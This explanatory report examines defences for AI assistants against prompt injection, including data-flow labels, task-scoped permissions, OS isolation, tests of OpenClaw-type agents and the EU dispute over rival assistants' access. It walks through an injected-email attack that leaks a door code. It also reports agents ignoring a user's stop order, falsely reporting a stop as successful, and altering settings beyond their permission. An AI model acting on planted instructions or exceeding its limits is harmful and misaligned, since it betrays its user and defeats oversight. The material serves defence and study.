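Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like this one are unfair to the defended systems. In practice, cautious agents without labels ask the user before every consequential action, and benchmarks ignore that effort. The researchers therefore counted how many approvals each agent would need. They also built PRUDENTIA, an extension of FIDES in which the planning model is told the labels and policies and can look for a plan that satisfies them. With GPT-5, the results on AgentDojo were:

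| Agent | Solved without asking | Solved with unlimited approvals | Approvals in all solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels and checks only | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| PRUDENTIA | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

PRUDENTIA, which uses labels, is the best answer so far to the approval fatigue seen in studies of permission prompts. It solved slightly more tasks than the agent without labels and needed about a seventh of the approvals. The remaining prompts appear when ordinary code detects a call that breaks the policy.

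Some of the saving comes from "endorsement". If a harmless e-mail lists ten errands, the user can declare the whole e-mail trusted once instead of approving ten separate actions. But a user who endorses the plumber's e-mail also endorses the line in white letters, and the checks will then let the code go to the burglar. An endorsement prompt would at least have to show the text as the model receives it, without the colours. Kolluri and colleagues leave the design of such prompts to future work and assume in their tests that users reject every attack. Anthropic's testers refused about one in seven dangerous commands, which suggests that this assumption is far too optimistic.

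The extra planning also adds expense and delay. With GPT-4o, an average banking task cost 0.38 US cents with labels and checks only, 1.54 cents with FIDES and 3.86 cents with PRUDENTIA. For office tasks, the figures were 1.04, 1.67 and 3.92 cents. These amounts are small for one request but not for a company that handles billions of them. Delay may matter more to users. With OpenAI's o4-mini, a travel task took 6.5 rounds with labels and checks only and 12.3 with PRUDENTIA, a difference that someone talking to a kitchen speaker would notice. The researchers had not tried to reduce the expense or the delay. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL's analysis of every call also takes a lot of time.

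### Permissions that fit one task

A simpler defence gives the agent only the functions a task needs. Security engineers call such a permission a capability, and a program can call a function only if it holds the capability for it. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) tested this on AgentDojo with a small operating-system kernel that kept the agent in an isolated process. Misled models tried 2,095 times to call functions they had not been given, and the kernel refused every call.

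*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents. Its system, CapScope, fixes the permissions for a task before the agent reads any of the project's files. With CapScope, the agent completed 68 of the 75 repairs and carried out the injected action in 3 of 75 runs, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under three looser arrangements.

Neither result does much to protect the door code. The agent needs the message-sending function to carry out the plumber request, and the attacker changes only the recipient. *ToolFence* calls this a within-tool attack and counters it by automatically refusing a call if a sensitive input, such as a recipient, came from the model's own output.

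*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines capabilities with a record of how data has moved. Each source and each action can be drawn as a point on a map, with an arrow wherever one can influence another. The underlying question is reachability, meaning whether a route leads from the stranger's e-mail to the sending of the code. There is a route when the recipient's address comes from the e-mail. Taking the address from Contacts removes that route but leaves the one from the e-mail to the calendar, so the assistant can still record the visit.

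PACE looks for such routes just before each call and proposes where to cut them. It also compares the call's effects with what the user's request authorizes. In tests on 1,167 pairs of cases, this comparison accounted for most of the gain in security. The version that Li and colleagues tested can allow a call that the route check would have blocked, if the request authorized it. The formal guarantee holds only when the final action follows the proposed cut.

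### When the e-mail decides what to do

These systems work best when the user's request determines the steps in advance. "Do what the plumber asks in his e-mail" doesn't, because the planner has to read the e-mail before it can write the program. Costa and colleagues classify about a fifth of AgentDojo's tasks this way, including more than 40% of those in banking and Slack. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these, as its policy requires, but a user who wanted a bill paid will consider that a failure.

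FIDES can sometimes complete a task while showing its planner very little untrusted information. When the user says "If someone has asked for a meeting, put it in my calendar", the second model answers only yes or no. The planner can read that answer fairly safely because a yes or no can't contain an instruction. A further query then extracts the date and passes it to the calendar as a variable. An attacker could still turn a "no" into a "yes", but couldn't add an action that the planner hadn't considered.

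Hiding text can also make an agent act on poor evidence. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change the password if any recent transaction looked suspicious. The planner could see the amounts and dates but not the descriptions, which were untrusted. It flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo counted the task as solved, and the agent broke no policy, but most users would want an assistant to read the description first.

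AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), includes helpful third-party instructions, like those in ordinary e-mails, and longer tasks that need planning along the way. Success on it would be better evidence of how a phone assistant performs than results on AgentDojo are.

### Who writes the labels and policies

Costa and colleagues labelled a data field in AgentDojo as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is reasonable for an experiment, but the maker of a real assistant doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use. Someone would have to decide, for every app on the phone, whether a contact's nickname, a photo's caption or a song title could come from an outsider.

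*APPA* (2026) proposes a gradual approach in which unlabeled data can pass through intermediate steps, and the system works out a label only when a check needs one. A limit fixed in advance prevents an unreliable classifier from labeling the data as safer than the developer allows. This approach would let a company start with mail and messages and add other apps later.

People also want different policies. Michael and Roesner give the example of a rule that passport details may go only to well-known airlines. This rule would frustrate a customer of a small travel agency and fail someone who never wants to share a passport number. They note that CaMeL and FIDES fix the policy in the system's design, while PRUDENTIA gives users some influence over it through approvals and endorsements.

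A model could instead write a policy for each task. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes a system in which a model drafts permissions from the user's request and other sources, and ordinary code validates them before any action takes effect. The user doesn't have to write rules, and the permissions expire with the task. But if the draft is too permissive and still passes validation, the code will allow actions it should block.

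The templates for declared actions are probably the most practical starting point for controls on platform assistants. Apple's schema for sending a message already has a separate input for the recipient, so Apple could require that input to come from a trusted source in every messaging app at once. A custom action called "tidy up" has no standard input to which Apple could apply such a rule.

### False text, and screens without labels

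An attacker can sometimes do harm without getting the assistant to call a tool. In FIDES, an e-mail can make the second model return an empty summary, which the planner will pass on. The policies of both FIDES and PRUDENTIA also treat showing text to the user as harmless, so an assistant can give its user false information without breaking any rule about tools. In one of PRUDENTIA's published runs, the user asked for the link to reset a password. The mailbox held a message from the company's own domain and another from a suspicious AOL address. The agent chose the right one, but the checks would also have let it show a link from the other message.

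Secrets can also leak through an assistant's choice of actions. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a certain specialist if a test result is positive. The clinic learns the result from the booking, even if the message contains only a name and a time. FIDES tracks data that moves directly from one place to another, so it doesn't prevent this kind of inference. Costa and colleagues accept the gap because closing it would require blocking almost every outgoing call after the assistant has read anything private.

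Labelling data as trusted or untrusted is much harder when an assistant operates apps through the screen, because a screenshot mixes the app's own buttons with messages, adverts and strangers' names. If the whole image counts as untrusted, so does every tap the assistant makes after the first screenshot.

Web pages are easier because they have a structure that software can read. Kolluri and colleagues tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark with simulated versions of Reddit and the programming site GitLab. They labelled buttons and menus as trusted and replaced posts by other users with variables. Attacks diverted an undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the site and the model. They never diverted PRUDENTIA, which also needed no approvals.

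The tasks, however, were only to post a comment or upvote a post, which an agent can do without reading what users wrote. A phone assistant choosing a pizza restaurant by its reviews would have to read such untrusted text. Someone also had to know which parts of the two sites came from users, and a phone assistant would need that information for thousands of apps.

### What shipped assistants use

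Apple lists redaction, spotlighting, confirmations and unlock requirements as defences developers can use, and says it used "some of these" in designing Siri AI. Siri's risk evaluation is a checkpoint between the model and the apps, but Apple hasn't said whether the evaluation tracks outside text, or how closely. If Siri recorded only that it had read an e-mail, it could ask for confirmation more often afterwards. To distinguish the address in Contacts from the one in the e-mail, it would need to label each value with its source.

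Google's known fixes for the calendar attacks on Gemini were confirmations and filters, not labels. The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried also seemed to rely on prompts or a reviewing model. FIDES and PRUDENTIA come largely from Microsoft researchers, who have published code for FIDES, so the company has the expertise to build such a system into Windows.

### How much a checkpoint can cover

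Every declared action passes through the orchestrator, but a check there would not have stopped the malicious Postmark connector, which misused legitimate requests. FIDES and PRUDENTIA assume that tools and their descriptions are honest, so they do not protect against tool poisoning. onToolCall covers only the agent that a developer builds. When Siri calls the same app, Apple's check applies instead.

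The orchestrator has the user's request, so it has better evidence than the operating system of what the user wanted, but it still depends on a model to interpret that request. If two contacts are called Glow and the planner picks the wrong one, every label is still "trusted", so the message goes out.

A misled model is unlikely to bypass a label check, because it doesn't control the labels or the policy. An attacker would do better to target the person who answers the remaining prompts or the company that assigned the labels.

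That company will usually be the maker of the platform, since labels are most useful when they follow data from one app to another. It could also pass the labels to other companies' assistants. If it doesn't, a third-party assistant on the same phone will receive the plumber's e-mail as plain text and have to infer what to trust.

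## Controls in the operating system

A check in the orchestrator stops only the calls that go through it, and many agents can also run commands on the computer. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that a file write refused by the file tool would succeed as a shell command, because the rule applied only to the file tool. Both routes go through the operating system, which can refuse the write in either case.

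### What the layer beneath can enforce

A program can't reach the disk, the network or another program's memory by itself. The processor runs ordinary programs in a restricted mode and reserves full control of the hardware for the kernel, the core of the operating system. (On many processors the kernel's mode is called ring 0, which is where the paper's title comes from.) To open a file, a program sends the kernel a request called a system call, and the kernel checks whether the program's account has the right to open it. The program can't skip this check because the processor enforces the restricted mode.

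This gives the operating system five controls that software above it can't reliably provide.

- Isolation keeps the assistant away from other programs' memory, windows and keystrokes.
- A separate identity gives the assistant an account of its own, with fewer rights than its user has. The system can then also tell the assistant's actions from the user's.
- Limits on files, network connections and sensors apply to everything the assistant runs, including code that the model wrote a moment ago.
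- Protected logs record what the assistant did in a place where it can't change the record. The agents that Li and colleagues tested kept their own records and trusted them too much. When resuming a session, all three accepted a forged entry in the transcript as a message from the user.
- A stop by the kernel ends every process that belongs to the assistant. An agent's own stop command is less dependable. Li and colleagues found that it could report success while the process kept running, because the task number referred only to a wrapper around the process.

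The researcher whose agent kept deleting her e-mails after she told it to stop needed a way to stop it through the operating system. But even the kernel can't recall a sent e-mail or end work already running on a company's server.

### Two principles and a counter-argument

The reasons for putting controls in the operating system long predate AI agents. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out principles that engineers still use. One, least privilege, gives each program only the rights its job requires. Another, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object, and calls for caution about reusing the result of an earlier check.

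For the plumber request, least privilege would give the assistant access to only one e-mail, one note and the calendar, and permission to send one message, for about a minute. Complete mediation would apply the same rules to declared actions, taps on the screen and shell commands.

In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson wrote that a check can be trusted only if programs cannot bypass it or tamper with it, and it is small enough for people to verify. Li and colleagues conclude that rules written in an agent's prompt, such as "never delete files without asking", meet none of these three requirements.

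Saltzer also helped write the best-known argument for putting functions in higher layers. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, which he published with David Reed and David Clark in 1984, uses the example of copying a file between two computers. The network can check each piece of data on the way, but a faulty disk at either end can still damage the file. The programs at the ends therefore have to compare the copy with the original, and once they do, the network's checks mainly save time. More generally, a lower layer can't fully provide a function that depends on knowledge only the ends have.

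The kernel is poorly placed to check whether an assistant did what its user meant, because it has access to neither the user's intent nor their words. The user knows the intent, and the orchestrator has the words. By this argument, the check is better done through confirmations and the orchestrator's data labels than in the operating system.

But the file-copying programs were both trying to make a good copy. An assistant that has accepted a planted instruction is acting for whoever planted it, so a check that relies on its cooperation gives no protection. Clark revisited the argument with Marjory Blumenthal in 2011 and concluded that a function belongs where people can trust it to run properly, which may not be at the ends. For assistants, this supports using both layers. The operating system can limit the damage a misled assistant does, and a higher layer can judge whether a permitted action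 is the right one.

### Windows accounts for agents

On Windows, an agent built as an ordinary program normally has the same access as its user. In October 2025 Microsoft announced a way to separate the agent's access from the user's. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) describes an agent workspace, in which each agent has its own Windows account and works in a separate session with its own desktop. The agent can click and type there while the user does something else. Because Windows treats the agent as a separate user, shutting down during a task may bring up the warning "Someone else is still using this PC."

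The first agent to use the workspace was Copilot Actions, an experimental feature that operates apps through the screen. Microsoft's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) explains that the workspace limits what the agent can see of the user's desktop, and that the user can watch the agent and take over. Microsoft also promises to defend the workspace under its usual rules for security boundaries, so it should treat any way out of the workspace as a flaw to fix. Microsoft decided that the program that copies data from an unlocked Recall archive was not a vulnerability, and made no such commitment about it.

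According to Microsoft, MCP tool servers that agents reach through the Windows registry also run by default in a separate session under an agent account, and can use only approved resources. A malicious server could therefore steal fewer files, but could still misuse any data the agent sent it.

The workspace leaves quite a lot within the agent's reach:

- With consent, it can read and change files in six of the user's folders: Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos.
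- It can use any app that is available to all users of the computer.
- It can open folders that every account on the computer can open, such as public ones.

At first, once the feature was on, agents that requested access to the six folders got it. Since a preview version in December 2025, Windows has asked the user for permission by default, and the user can choose "always", "every time" or "never" for each agent. The choice covers all six folders together, so an agent that needs one spreadsheet from Documents also gets access to the family photos and to Downloads, where many people keep files from strangers.

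All three parts of the lethal trifecta can still be present in this workspace, because the agent can find private data in Documents, read an injected instruction in Downloads, and send the data out through a browser. The separate account should still keep the agent from acting as the user on every website where the user is signed in, because browsers store saved passwords and signed-in sessions in the user's profile, outside the six folders.

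Microsoft warns that malicious content in a document or on the screen can override an agent's instructions and lead it to steal data or install malware. The feature is off by default and only an administrator can turn it on, but it is then on for everyone who uses the computer.

Microsoft's stated principles call for permissions that are granular, specific and limited in time, but the preview gives agents permanent access to six whole folders. The principles also call for an activity log in which Windows can detect tampering. Microsoft (2025) says company administrators will be able to follow the actions of agent accounts in the ordinary Windows event logs.

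In December 2025 the workspace was a preview for Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a general release since. In 2026 it did make one part of its agent security generally available, a more flexible tool for developers.

### Containers that enforce a policy

Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) introduced Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC) in June. A developer lists the files and network destinations that an agent needs, and Windows blocks the rest.

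MXC offers two main kinds of isolation. Process isolation puts a boundary around a single program in the user's own environment and is fast enough for coding. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent uses it to contain code that the model writes. Session isolation resembles the agent workspace. It gives the agent a separate account and no access to the user's clipboard, screen or keyboard input, which prevents the agent from typing into or imitating the user's windows. The first release supported only non-interactive sessions, so it didn't suit agents that work through the screen.

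*Microsoft Execution Containers*, Microsoft's October announcement of the general release, gives the example of an agent that has to update a website. The agent is allowed to change the site's files and read the production server's settings, but not to change those settings. It might decide that changing them is the quickest way to finish, which could be technically sensible and still break the site. The container blocks the change whatever the model decides, and the agent can't rewrite the policy, which is outside its control. A filter for planted instructions would have found nothing in this example because no attacker is involved.

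According to InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026), Microsoft's documentation warned developers not to treat the container profiles in the June preview as security boundaries yet, and the preview's filtering of outgoing network traffic did not work. The general release may have fixed both problems. Microsoft also plans to offer very small virtual machines, which isolate software more strongly than a process does, because research shows that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes.

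Companies stand to benefit first. *Microsoft Expands Windows Security for AI and Enterprise IT* (Noureen, 2026) reports that in November Microsoft presented the containers as a way for organizations to govern their agents. According to Millward, policies for managing the containers through Intune, Microsoft's tool for administering company computers, were still to come in October. Home users mostly get the limits that the agent's developer chose to declare.

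Developers can also run the agent in the user's own session. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes this arrangement, in which Windows tags the processes the agent starts and runs its tool calls in containers. The agent can work directly with whatever the user has open, but it is also much closer to the user's data, so the containers and filters have to work correctly.

### Phones

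Phones isolated programs from each other long before they had AI agents. Android gives every app its own Linux account, and Windows now applies the same idea to agents. iOS relies on sandbox rules, which the kernel enforces, and on entitlements, which are special rights that Apple approves and an app's digital signature protects. Both systems show an indicator while an app uses the camera or microphone. Android also has switches that cut off either one for all apps.

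| | Windows tools for agents | Android | iOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of isolation | An account or container for an agent | An account for each app | A sandbox for each app |
| Personal files | Six folders, or a developer's list | The app's own, plus what the user shares | The app's own, plus what the user shares |
| Internet destinations | Containers can restrict them | Ordinary apps can contact any server | Ordinary apps can contact any server |
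| Operating other apps | On the agent's own desktop | Only with special permission | Not available to ordinary apps |

Phone operating systems have weak controls over network access. A user can deny a weather app access to the microphone, but can't easily limit it to contacting the weather service. A list of permitted destinations, like the one in Microsoft's containers, would make it harder for an app to send stolen data elsewhere.

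The limits in the table are also those for ordinary apps, which don't include assistants built into the platform. Siri is part of iOS, so Apple decides what it can access. On Android, the phone's maker can give an assistant rights that no app from a store can get, as ZTE did for the Doubao assistant. The closest equivalent to the Windows workspace on either phone system is the virtual environment in which Gemini operates other apps. It limits Gemini to selected apps during screen control, but not when Gemini reads mail through a connection the user has set up.

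### Four agents without enough protection

Open-source agents do many of an operating system's jobs without its protections. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four OpenClaw-type agents, which run on the user's own computer, connect to mail, files and chat services, and gain abilities from skills that anyone can publish. By spring 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw, five of them critical.

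The tests covered four systems, including OpenClaw. IronClaw is a security-focused rewrite of OpenClaw, and Nanobot has a core of fewer than 6,000 lines of code. Nvidia's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container that restricts its access to files and the network.

Each agent ran on a virtual computer that the researchers reset before every attack. A monitor in the kernel recorded which files the agent changed and which servers it contacted, so the results did not depend on the agent's account of its actions. The attacks came from a malicious skill or from a person who was allowed to send the agent messages. An attack counted as a success if it worked at least once in three tries.

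| Target of the attacks | Number | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running injected commands or downloaded code | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Data of other users and skills | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| The agent's code and settings, and secrets on the computer | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unauthorized messages and web requests | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Logs and security audits | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
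| All successful attacks | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

(Four of the attacks did not apply to IronClaw and one did not apply to Nanobot, because those agents lack the feature under attack.)

OpenClaw failed every test. One of its protections was an audit that searched skills for "eval", a command that runs text as code. It detected the command only if the parentheses were on the same line, so an attacker could evade the audit by adding a line break.

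Nanobot blocked all five attacks on the agent's code, its settings and the computer's secrets, but only because the researchers had turned on its sandbox, which its documentation recommends but which is off by default. NemoClaw was the only agent to block a request to fetch an arbitrary web page, because of its network filter. Pirch and colleagues conclude that developers could fix many of the flaws with known techniques, such as sandboxes, network filters, separate permissions for each skill, and logs that skills can't overwrite. Each of the four agents already has some of these protections, so combining them would help.

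Other flaws need more than a standard technique. All four agents, for example, let one user extract a secret that another user had told them, because nothing kept the users' data apart. Operating systems solved this problem for programs decades ago by giving each program its own memory. An agent could likewise keep a separate context for each person and each tool. This separation matters more for an assistant on a kitchen speaker, which a whole family may share, than for one on a phone.

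All four agents also sent messages to outsiders when an attacker told them to. A filter can limit which accounts an agent may contact, but a useful assistant sometimes has to write to someone new.

The hardest flaw to fix is that models mix instructions with data. Computers once had a similar weakness, because attackers could place code in memory meant for data and get the processor to run it. Modern processors can block code from running in memory marked as data. Models have no equivalent protection for the text in their prompts, so Pirch and colleagues recommend labels and checks outside the model.

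Most of the tests used an open model, Qwen 3.5. When the researchers used GPT-5.5 instead, the number of successful attacks fell from 7 to 6 on IronClaw and from 16 to 5 on OpenClaw. The IronClaw result supports Pirch and colleagues' argument that the weaknesses lie mainly in the agents' design. On OpenClaw, the more cautious model stopped many of the attacks, but a real attacker would adapt them to the new model, which the researchers had not done.

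These percentages and counts don't apply to Siri or Gemini, which have different designs and don't accept commands from anyone who can send a chat message. The finding about partial protection probably applies to them too. IronClaw sandboxed its tools, but a small mistake still let an attacker change its settings.

### Permitted steps that add up to a theft

Suppose the assistant in the plumber example has its own account, a container and a network filter, and all of them work perfectly. The assistant is allowed to read the e-mail and the note and to send messages, so it can still e-mail the door code to the burglar. That message goes first to the user's own mail provider, as every outgoing e-mail does, over an encrypted connection. At the kernel level, this is a permitted program sending a few hundred bytes to a permitted server, so the kernel does not block it.

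*AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mismatch between the task a user authorizes and the access an operating system grants. The system grants access to resources such as files and network connections, which a program can combine in far more ways than the task needs. An attacker can therefore cause harm without breaking any individual rule. For example, an agent that may fetch data, summarize it, write a report and upload the report can leak secrets using only those permitted steps.

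Finer permissions help only up to a point. The system could let the assistant read only one e-mail, which would protect the others, but the assistant would still need to read the door code and send it.

Ordinary permissions are still useful. If the assistant can't access the front door's lock while handling a request about mail, the same planted line can't open the door. Permissions can prevent most attacks that need access beyond what the task requires, but not those that misuse access the task does require.

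### An operating system built around tasks

AgenticOS is a proposal, mostly from engineers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, for an operating system that grants permission for tasks instead of resources. It would work roughly like this:

1. Before an agent starts, it submits a manifest, a structured list of the documents it will read, the places it will send data and the steps that need a person's approval.
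2. A builder program creates an environment that contains only the functions on that list. It includes no general function for opening files or network connections, so the agent's code has nothing to call if it wants to do something else.
3. When the agent requests an action, such as sending a message, a mediator compares the request with the manifest. It also checks where the data came from and what the agent did earlier.
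4. If the mediator agrees, a gateway carries out the action and the system logs it. The gateway holds the passwords, so the agent never has them.

Zhao and colleagues assume that an attacker may control the agent completely, so security depends on the manifest and the software that enforces it.

In the plumber example, the result depends on how specific the manifest is. If it permits one message to the plumber's address in Contacts, the mediator refuses the burglar's address. If it permits "sending messages", the code goes to the burglar as before. Zhao and colleagues assume that manifests come from a trusted source, but on a phone a model would probably have to write a suitably narrow one for each request, such as "send him the door code". The model could do this before reading the e-mail, as the planning model does in CaMeL, but it would then have the same difficulty as CaMeL with requests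 like "do what the plumber asks", whose steps depend on the e-mail.

The mediator could also track the flow of data, and the proposal includes labels for this and human approval for risky combinations. Researchers have built much the same tools into orchestrators. Moving them into the operating system would make them harder to bypass, but no better at inferring what the user meant. Zhao and colleagues accept that no method can determine the purpose of arbitrary code in every case.

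Nobody has shown that the design works in practice. The paper reports no implementation or experiment, so it is unknown how often manifests would be too broad or how much the extra checks would slow an assistant down. Existing programs could not run unchanged inside the agent's environment, which is a serious obstacle for any system that needs apps. The closest evidence is the seL4 experiment, in which a small kernel refused every call to a function the agent did not have access to. This result supports the second step of the design, but not the claim that an operating system can catch a wrong recipient.

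Phone operating systems may be able to adopt part of the idea without a complete redesign. If iOS granted permission to use Apple's "sendMessage" action with one specific recipient, instead of permission to send messages in general, it would have most of what the plumber example needs.

### When one program can reach everything

A system that judges tasks needs a powerful component. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their mediator would be more complex than the kernel and that an error could let a harmful action through. They suggest splitting it into isolated parts for files, web requests and models, so that a flaw in one part doesn't expose the others.

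The danger grows if the assistant itself holds the user's authority. Li and colleagues describe coding agents that by default run whatever the model outputs with the user's full authority, whether the idea came from the user, a web page or a downloaded skill. They checked such agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a true equivalent in the agents, and 65 were missing, most of them protections. Helper agents inherited all the permissions of the agent that started them. Even a model meant to review permissions received text that the agent under review could influence.

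A sandbox around the whole agent reduces its authority but adds no divisions inside it. This matters even more for a platform assistant, because it may have access to mail, messages, photos and door locks that the operating system keeps separate. An attacker who misleads the assistant doesn't have to bypass that separation, since the assistant already has permission to cross it, and this makes the assistant a single point of failure for the whole device.

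The kernel is already a single point of failure in every computer. Engineers accept this because a kernel's security checks follow fixed rules that people can inspect and test. For the seL4 kernel, they have proved mathematically that the code meets its specification. They have no comparable way to verify a language model, so it is risky to concentrate authority in the model, even though it is reasonable to concentrate the enforcement of rules in the kernel.

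A safer assistant would run its model in a process with almost no permissions. Small, separate services would control access to mail, messages and locks, and each would grant the model only what the current task needs. Someone who misled the model while it was reading mail could not then use it to unlock the front door. It is hard to judge from outside how far Siri and Gemini already work this way.

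### How far the operating system's control reaches

The operating system controls access to every file, network connection and sensor on a device, so it covers more than any check on declared actions. It does not control what happens on other machines. If an agent on Google's servers sends an e-mail from the user's Gmail account, the phone's operating system is not involved. Similarly, the user's operating system does not control agents that run on Microsoft's cloud PCs. These PCs keep a misled agent off the user's own computer but need their own controls.

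The kernel has the least information about what the user wanted. On phones, declared actions could narrow this gap.

Kernel restrictions are the hardest control for a misled model to bypass. It would need a flaw in the system or an overly permissive policy. Such policies are much more common than kernel flaws, and the policy on the six folders in the Windows preview is one example. Kernel flaws may also become easier to find as models improve at hacking.

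The maker of the operating system decides which limits exist. Administrators can tighten them on company computers, and home users can change a few settings. The maker also decides which permissions its own assistant has and which of those a competitor's assistant can get, so a rule that protects users from a misled assistant can also protect the maker from competition.

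## The European dispute over what rival assistants may reach

In most countries, the maker of an operating system largely decides how much a competitor's assistant can do on its devices. In the European Union, the Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits that freedom, and in 2026 it led to two disputes over AI assistants. Apple has kept Siri AI off European iPhones, and Google has until August 2027 to open most of 11 listed Android features to Gemini's competitors.

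### What Article 6(7) requires

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. The European Commission, which enforces the law, decides which companies and products it covers. Its list includes iOS, iPadOS, Android and Windows, but not the operating systems of Apple's Mac computers or Vision Pro headset.

Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires the maker of a listed operating system to give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features that its own services use. If Siri can wake to a spoken phrase, read the screen and act in other apps, ChatGPT must be able to do so equally well. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* gives the maximum fine for breaking the DMA as 10% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated violations.

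Under the article's safety exception, a gatekeeper may take "strictly necessary and proportionate" measures to keep rivals' access from compromising the integrity of the operating system, the virtual assistant or the features concerned. The gatekeeper has to justify each measure.

"Integrity" is a narrower term than "security" or "privacy". *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer legal analysis, recounts that the Commission read the integrity exception strictly in its 2025 decision on how Apple must open the iPhone to other companies' headphones and smartwatches. The Commission concluded that lawmakers had considered security and data protection as separate justifications and rejected them. It also held that a company can't justify a restriction by claiming that only it deserves trust, because outsiders can't verify that claim.

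This reading fits AI assistants poorly. When an assistant is tricked into sending a user's door code to a burglar, the operating system is intact and every permission has worked as designed. If "integrity" covers only tampering with the system, the exception does not cover the most distinctive danger of these products.

Under Article 6(7), it also matters who runs each control. If an iPhone owner wanted ChatGPT to handle the plumber request, ChatGPT would need Apple's index to find the note with the door code and an App Intent to send the message. Apple runs the index, the software that calls the intents, and the code that decides when to ask for confirmation. A check at any of these points could stop the theft, but it could also make ChatGPT slower and more tiresome to use than Siri.

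### Siri AI stays off European iPhones

On 8 June 2026, the day it presented Siri AI, Apple announced that iPhones and iPads in the EU would not get it. Apple Watches there also lack it, because they need a paired iPhone that has it. Macs and Vision Pro headsets in the EU do get Siri AI, because the DMA's list does not include them.

Apple said releasing Siri AI on European iPhones would force it to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps, without essential protections. It had proposed an intermediary called the Trusted System Agent, through which rival assistants would reach the same features as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce this agent gradually over 18 months, but the European Commission refused.

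The European Commission says that nothing in the DMA prohibits Siri AI and that Apple alone decided to withhold it. According to the Commission, Apple made no concrete proposal that would comply with the law and asked only for an exemption of 18 months or more. The Commission says such an exemption would be illegal and might have entrenched Apple in a market that is still forming. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, compared the request to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit (Newsday, 2026).

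Apple and the Commission both describe a period of about 18 months in which Siri AI would have had access that its rivals at least partly lacked, which Apple calls a rollout and the Commission calls an exemption. They also disagree about whether the agent would eventually have given rivals equivalent access, and outsiders can't settle that without the full proposal.

There are good arguments for and against the delay. A gradual opening lets engineers find flaws while few people are exposed to them. But an assistant becomes more useful as it accumulates memories and habits, so a competitor that arrives 18 months late may never catch up.

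The Commission has accepted a delay in Google's case. Gemini is already on sale in Europe, but its competitors may have to wait until August 2027 for equal access, more than a year after the Commission's decision. Google has a fixed list of duties with binding dates, whereas Apple wanted to set the pace itself. Still, a similar list with dates for the iPhone looks like a plausible compromise.

Talks have continued. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). By early November the outlook was "optimistic", according to mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), but on 8 December Siri AI was still missing from European iPhones and iPads. trend.at's *Apple-Chef* (2026) reports that Cook's successor, John Ternus, wants to make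 it available to everyone while preserving privacy and security. The dispute has also kept Apple's new smart-home display, Homeview, out of the EU.

mobiFlip regards the DMA as a pretext. It argues that Apple could have released Siri AI without some features, and probably had not finished it, since many languages were missing. Missing languages may well have made the decision easier, but they don't explain why a Mac in Berlin has Siri AI and an iPhone next to it does not. The cost to European users is real in any case. Markeviciute (2026), in an opinion piece for Euronews, writes that the delay has turned the DMA into a consumer issue, and asks what measurable benefits the law has brought.

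### What is known about the Trusted System Agent

Apple has published very little about how the agent would work. Its June statement describes it in one sentence. The fullest account is in a paper about Google's operating system, which Apple (2026) sent to the Commission in May as a response to the draft rules for Android. The paper proposes a "trusted OS agent", apparently the same idea. Its description suggests a process like this:

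1. The user opens a rival assistant in a way equivalent to opening the platform's own.
2. The rival's model interprets the request and tells the system's agent, in ordinary language, what it wants done.
3. The agent, which is part of the operating system, limits what data the rival receives and withholds especially sensitive material.
4. The agent checks the proposed action, asks the user to confirm it where appropriate, and turns it into calls to apps.

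This could protect the door code from the rival's maker, because the code would never reach the rival's servers. The rival would ask the agent to send the code to the plumber, and the agent would find the note, take the plumber's address from Contacts and send the message.

It would be harder to protect the code from the burglar. If the rival assistant reads the e-mail and follows the instruction hidden in it, the assistant will ask the agent to send the code to the fake scheduling office. The agent can detect the problem only if it knows that the address came from a stranger's text or has the user's own words. Apple wants actions to stay within "actual expressed user intent", but doesn't explain how its agent would learn that intent when the user was talking to another company's assistant.

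The paper also leaves open whether the agent is a language model. Apple calls it "AI-native" and gives it a natural-language interface, which suggests that it is, at least in part. In that case it would be a probabilistic control, and an attacker who had misled the rival's model could try to mislead Apple's too. Rivals would also depend on Apple's model to interpret their requests correctly, so even an assistant that planned well would get poor results if the agent misread them.

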